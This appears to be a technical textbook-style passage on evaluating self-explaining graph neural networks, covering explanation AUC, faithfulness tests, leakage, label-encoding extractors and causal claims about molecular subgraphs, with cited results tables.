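Test accuracy alone doesn't show that the selected subgraph explains the prediction or, for molecules, causes the property, though developers of subgraph methods often make both claims. The subgraph also has to match the true motif, and the model's prediction has to depend on it. A model can predict accurately, select the true motif, or depend on the selected subgraph without doing the other two, so each needs its own measure.

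### Measuring the match and the dependence

Explanation AUC measures how well the selection matches the motif. It is the ROC-AUC of the edge scores, meaning the chance that a random motif edge has a higher score than a random edge from the rest of the graph. Suppose two motif edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other edges score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The motif edge has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Computing the AUC requires knowing the motif. It evaluates only the extractor, so it would be the same even if the predictor ignored the scores.

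Whether the prediction depends on the selection is a question of faithfulness. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, split it into two parts. A selected subgraph R is sufficient if changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction alone, and necessary if changes to R alter it:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

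Here d is the distance between the model's predicted label probabilities for the original graph G and a changed graph G′. The distribution $p_R$ generates changes to the rest of the graph with R held fixed, and $p_C$ generates changes to R with the rest held fixed. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of two scores between 0 and 1, exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec). If changes to the rest shift the prediction by 0.1 on average and changes to R shift it by 0.5, the scores are 0.90 and 0.39, and the faithfulness is 0.55.

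The result depends heavily on which changes the test makes. Suppose only one selected edge matters to the prediction. A common necessity test deletes each selected edge with a fixed probability, say 0.3, so it removes the important edge 30% of the time whether the selection has 2 edges or 20. Adding irrelevant edges to the selection therefore doesn't lower the score. Deleting exactly one randomly chosen edge would remove the important one 50% of the time in the small selection and 5% of the time in the large one. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's selection from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score on the common test rose from 18 to 21 out of 100, while the score on a test with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34.

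Perfect faithfulness isn't a useful target for an ordinary GNN. If every change to a graph changes the network's output, only the entire graph is both sufficient and necessary, whatever the network has learned. A model with a separate extractor and predictor can, in principle, avoid this problem.

### Accuracy without the motif, and the motif without accuracy

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports accuracy and explanation AUC on Spurious-Motif as percentages averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

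| Model | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | AUC, b = 0.5 | Accuracy, b = 0.9 | AUC, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 39.87 (1.30) | – | 38.57 (2.31) | – |
| GIN, selector of Yu and colleagues | 54.36 (7.09) | 57.29 (14.35) | 46.19 (5.63) | 47.29 (13.39) |
| GIN with DIR | 45.49 (3.81) | 78.15 (1.32) | 37.61 (2.02) | 49.08 (3.66) |
| GIN with GSAT | 52.74 (4.08) | 78.45 (3.12) | 44.22 (5.57) | 71.97 (4.41) |
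| GIN with GSAT, fine-tuned | 46.62 (2.95) | 85.55 (2.57) | 39.74 (2.20) | 83.59 (2.56) |
| PNA | 68.15 (2.39) | – | 61.40 (3.56) | – |
| PNA with GSAT | 68.74 (2.24) | 83.34 (2.17) | 57.01 (2.95) | 88.66 (2.44) |

At bias 0.5, Yu and colleagues' selector raised GIN's accuracy by 14.5 points, more than any other method on that backbone, with an explanation AUC of only 57.29. The AUC varied so much across runs that some may have found much of the motif. But at bias 0.9, the selector still raised accuracy by 7.6 points with an average AUC slightly below chance, so finding the motif can't account for most of that gain.

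The opposite happened with GSAT. At bias 0.9, fine-tuning a trained GIN gave an AUC almost 12 points higher than training from scratch, but an accuracy 4.5 points lower. PNA with GSAT reached an AUC of 88.66 but still scored below plain PNA. One likely reason is that GSAT rarely removes the other edges, so the predictor can keep using the base even when every motif edge ranks above it.

On the digit graphs of MNIST-75sp, DIR had an accuracy of 88.51%, but its explanation AUC was 32.35. An AUC that far below 50 means DIR systematically ranked the background above the digit.

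### Leakage through node representations

As in the ethanol example, node vectors computed on the entire graph contain traces of unselected neighbours, and a predictor can use them. Take a triangle motif with nodes a, b and c, and let c also have an edge to a base node d. The motif nodes start as (1, 0, 0). The base node starts as (0, 1, 0) if the base is a ladder and as (0, 0, 1) if it is a wheel. One message-passing layer adds each node's vector to those of its neighbours:

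| Node | With a ladder | With a wheel |
|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| b | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| c | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Sum over the triangle | (9, 1, 0) | (9, 0, 1) |

The extractor selected exactly the motif, so its explanation AUC is 100%. But the sum still differs between bases, and the classifier can predict from that difference alone. Recomputing the vectors on the isolated triangle gives (9, 0, 0) in both cases. A sufficiency test would also expose the problem, because replacing the ladder with a wheel changes the prediction.

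Azzolin and colleagues describe this design fault and three related ones. In many models, unselected edges keep a weight above zero, the final readout includes unselected nodes, or extra connections let distant nodes exchange messages directly. They cite *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) for the finding that the predictors of popular self-explaining models seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to the models' own explanations.

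The team then repaired the faults in existing models and measured accuracy on shifted test graphs. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy and faithfulness out of 100 and standard deviations in brackets. LECI is a 2023 method for learning invariant subgraphs, Motif2 is a variant of GOOD-Motif, and LBAPcore contains drug compounds.

| Model and dataset | Repair | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
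|---|---|---|---|
| LECI, coloured digits | none | 26 (10) | 48 (11) |
| LECI, coloured digits | readout over selected part | 58 (12) | 58 (3) |
| LECI, coloured digits | the same, plus zero weights and local messages | 75 (6) | 61 (1) |
| CIGA, Motif2 | none | 46 (10) | 38 (8) |
| CIGA, Motif2 | readout over selected part | 45 (9) | 54 (4) |
| GSAT, Motif2 | none | 75 (6) | 58 (1) |
| GSAT, Motif2 | readout over selected part | 59 (6) | 60 (6) |
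| GSAT, Motif2 | zero weights | 86 (3) | 42 (7) |
| CIGA, LBAPcore | none | 69 (1) | 33 (2) |
| CIGA, LBAPcore | readout over selected part | 59 (7) | 9 (6) |

The best result was for LECI on the coloured digits, where accuracy almost tripled and faithfulness also rose. For GSAT on Motif2, restricting the readout lowered accuracy by 16 points. Azzolin and colleagues consider such a loss natural when the selection is poor, and GSAT's selections overlapped little with the true motifs. Setting the weights of unselected edges to zero had the reverse effect, raising accuracy and lowering faithfulness. In another set of GSAT runs, it disrupted training and accuracy on Motif2 fell from 92% to 53%, probably because gradient descent works poorly with exact zeros.

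Azzolin and colleagues report that the restricted readout raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons, excluding those on LBAPcore and the sentence graphs of SST2. On these two datasets, faithfulness fell in four of six comparisons. Explanations tended to give nearly equal scores across the entire graph, and an ordinary GIN was about as accurate as the specialized models. The graphs in these datasets may have no small subgraph that is enough for the prediction.

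Faithfulness also matters for generalization. If a model selects the invariant subgraph perfectly but its prediction still changes with the rest of the graph, a new environment can change the prediction. A theorem in the same paper makes this quantitative. With p(y|G) for the probability that the model gives the correct label, it bounds the difference between familiar (id) and shifted (ood) data:

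$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{id}\,p(y|G) - \mathbb{E}_{ood}\,p(y|G)\Big| \leq \mathbb{E}\Big[k_1\big(\lambda^{id}_{topo} + \lambda^{ood}_{topo}\big) + k_2\big(\lambda^{id}_{feat} + \lambda^{ood}_{feat}\big) + \lambda^{id}_{suff} + \lambda^{ood}_{suff}\Big]$$

The first four λ terms measure how much the selected edges and features differ from the true invariant ones, and the last two measure how much the prediction changes with the rest of the graph. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how sharply the model responds to its input. Most earlier work tries to reduce only the first four terms. A small bound guarantees similar performance on both kinds of data, but the model could still perform badly on both, since a model that always guesses has a performance difference of zero.

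Azzolin and colleagues checked the relationship with LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three Motif splits. The difference shrank as faithfulness and the match with the invariant subgraph increased together, with a correlation of −0.83 (−0.74 with accuracy in place of p(y|G)). The correlation is strong, but it comes from only three models on closely related synthetic data.

### Soft scores are not probabilities

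Leakage aside, the scores themselves may not mean what they seem to. A score of 0.7 looks like the probability that an edge belongs to the explanation. On that reading, the model's output should be the average of its predictions over all the subgraphs that one could draw with those probabilities. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, call this average the subgraph multilinear extension:

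$$F_c(\alpha; G) = \sum_{G_c \subseteq G} f_c(G_c) \prod_{e \in G_c} \alpha_e \prod_{e \notin G_c} (1 - \alpha_e)$$

Here $f_c$ is the predictor and $\alpha_e$ is the score of edge $e$. A graph with 30 edges has over a billion such subgraphs, so attention-based models instead run the predictor once on a soft graph, in which each edge is weighted by its score.

The shortcut of using edge scores as weights gives a different answer from averaging over subgraphs when the GNN has two or more layers, even without any nonlinearity. Suppose a message travels from a node to its neighbour and back along an edge with a score of 0.5. The message returns at full strength if the edge is present and not at all if it is absent, so its average strength is 0.5. In the soft graph, the message crosses an edge of weight 0.5 twice and returns with strength 0.25. Chen and colleagues report that the error can be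 larger for more complicated GNNs.

Chen and colleagues also propose measuring counterfactual fidelity, which is how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the extracted subgraph. GSAT's counterfactual fidelity was low compared with a simulation of the full average, both on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset, and on the Mutag molecules. To fix this, they propose the graph multilinear network (GMT), which draws random subgraphs during training and averages the predictions. It then freezes the extractor and trains a new predictor without the sampling. They report gains of up to 10% in both interpretability and generalization across 12 benchmarks.

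### When the selection encodes the label

Even if the predictor receives only the extracted subgraph, information from the rest of the graph can still reach it. The extractor takes the entire graph as input, so its choice of edges can encode the label.

A model can have a high explanation AUC and still predict entirely from the spurious piece. For example, in the two-piece graphs where the spurious piece (a grid or a hexagon) matches the label 85% of the time in training and 20% in the test, suppose the invariant piece has six edges and the rest of the graph has 20. An extractor could keep all six edges of the invariant piece when the graph has a grid and drop one when it has a hexagon. The predictor could then identify the spurious piece by checking whether all six edges are present. With scores of 1 for kept edges and 0 for all others, the explanation AUC is 100% for graphs with a grid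 and 92% for graphs with a hexagon, but the model's test accuracy is 20%.

Detecting this requires changing the graph and rerunning the extractor, because the predictor's input never includes the grid or hexagon.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that such models can be optimal. The theorem assumes that every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each label. The extractor works out the label from the entire graph and selects the matching marker, and the predictor translates the marker back into the label. This solution achieves the lowest possible loss for GSAT, CAL, a version of GMT and two other methods if the labels are deterministic, the extractor's scores take only two extreme values and the selection can't be empty. So GMT's better approximation of the average doesn't rule out this solution.

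In an example called RBGV, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue or more red nodes. Every graph also has one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The extractor selects the green node from a graph with four red and three blue nodes, and the violet node from a graph with three red and four blue nodes. Accuracy is perfect, even though both selected nodes occur in every graph and their presence gives no information about the label. Swapping green and violet gives an equally accurate model with the opposite explanations.

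The information bottleneck favours this solution. If both labels are equally common, the choice of node carries 1 bit about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so the exact objective is 1 − β, the highest value possible. Selecting all the red and blue nodes, which actually determine the label, also gives 1 bit about the label but more than 1 bit about the graph, and therefore scores lower for any β above zero. (This calculation follows from the definitions and isn't in the paper.)

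To test whether real networks can learn this, Azzolin and colleagues trained models with a second loss that rewarded selecting designated irrelevant nodes, such as background pixels in digit graphs and punctuation in sentences. GSAT's selections matched the designated nodes with F1 scores of 94% to 100%, and its accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points across four datasets. A company could use this method to train a model that relies on a protected attribute but displays an innocent explanation.

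The trained models also provide a test for faithfulness metrics, because a good metric should reject all of their explanations. The table gives the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each metric rejected, using up to 50 changed versions of each graph. SST2P is the sentence dataset.

| Change to the rest of the graph | RBGV | Sentences (SST2P) | MUTAG | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all of it | 12 | 51 | 21 | 65 |
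| Remove random edges | 11 | 14 | 70 | 99 |
| Swap it with another graph's | 3 | 7 | 99 | 99 |
| Any subgraph that contains the selection (EST) | 49 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The last row is the team's own metric, the extension sufficiency test (EST). With g for the extractor, it looks for the largest change in the prediction over every graph between the selection and the full graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f_c(g(G)),\, f_c(g(G'))\big)$$

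In the RBGV graph with four red and three blue nodes, removing everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which is a tie. The extractor's rule assigns ties to green, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes. It also passes when edges are removed, because that doesn't change the node counts. EST can instead remove two red nodes, which leaves three blue and two red and flips the prediction. The 3% for swapping is surprising, because swapping in more blue nodes than red should also flip the prediction.

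EST still misses half of the bad explanations on RBGV. Its rejection rate rose to about 65% when the team allowed more changes per graph. It can also reject a good explanation when a changed graph is so unusual that this alone flips the prediction. It can't detect padding, because an explanation that selects the entire graph always passes. When trained normally, GSAT selected the sentence graphs in full and had a rejection rate of 0%.

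Models can also learn to encode the label without any such reward. Azzolin and colleagues trained several selectors with their usual losses but chose settings that favoured small selections. SMGNN, another selector that scores nodes, classified RBGV graphs with 98.9% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes, and digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. EST rejected 87% and 99.5% of these explanations, respectively. In the same experiment, GSAT selected the digits correctly, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. Whether a model's explanations are faithful therefore depends on details of training that can't be inferred from its accuracy.

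Forbidding markers won't help when no small subgraph determines the label, as with the red and blue counts. For such cases, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proposes dual-channel networks, which pair a subgraph selector with a simple interpretable rule.

### Calling a molecular subgraph causal

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) notes that most real datasets have no ground-truth explanations, so nobody can compute an explanation AUC for them. Mutag is an exception because researchers conventionally treat the −NO₂ and −NH₂ groups in mutagenic molecules as the correct explanation. GSAT had an explanation AUC of 99.60 on Mutag in 2022. In the 2026 experiments with small selections on MUTAG, it highlighted single atoms instead of functional groups, and EST rejected 64.5% of its explanations. A good score on one benchmark therefore doesn't show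 that a method's explanations are reliable under other settings.

A low training loss does not show that an explanation matches the ground truth. Miao and colleagues tracked PGExplainer and GraphMask, two methods that explain an already trained GNN, on Mutag. Both selected good explanations within the first five to ten epochs, while their loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations much worse. A user choosing by loss, without the known groups to check against, would have kept the later, worse version.

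Faithfulness tests don't need ground truth, but they only measure whether the model relies on the selected subgraph. If a model relies on a scaffold and selects it, the explanation is perfectly faithful even if the scaffold has no effect on the molecule's activity. High accuracy in several new environments makes a shortcut less likely, provided that the shortcut's relation to the label changed in those environments. Until someone tests the effect of changing the molecule, it is safer to call the subgraph "the part this model uses" than the "causal subgraph".

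An experimental check would compare compounds that differ in the selected group and little else. For the −OH group in phenol, four compounds are enough for a first test:

| | −OH present | −OH replaced by −OCH₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Aromatic ring | phenol | anisole |
| Saturated ring | cyclohexanol | methoxycyclohexane |

Only phenol is noticeably acidic. Comparing the columns shows that the acidity requires −OH, and comparing the rows shows that it also requires the aromatic ring.

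Drug activity is harder to test because changing a group also changes a compound's shape and solubility. Chemists would need control compounds with a change of similar size outside the selected group. They would also need to record the model's prediction for each compound before measuring them all in the same assay, at several concentrations and with repeats. The most informative compounds are those where the selected group and the suspected shortcut predict different results, such as a compound with the group on a scaffold that was mostly inactive in training.

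Databases such as ChEMBL already contain many pairs of similar compounds, so a first check can use existing measurements. But the two measurements in a pair often come from different laboratories, and the chemists' choice of compounds can create a shortcut, like the side chain that one laboratory added only to active compounds.
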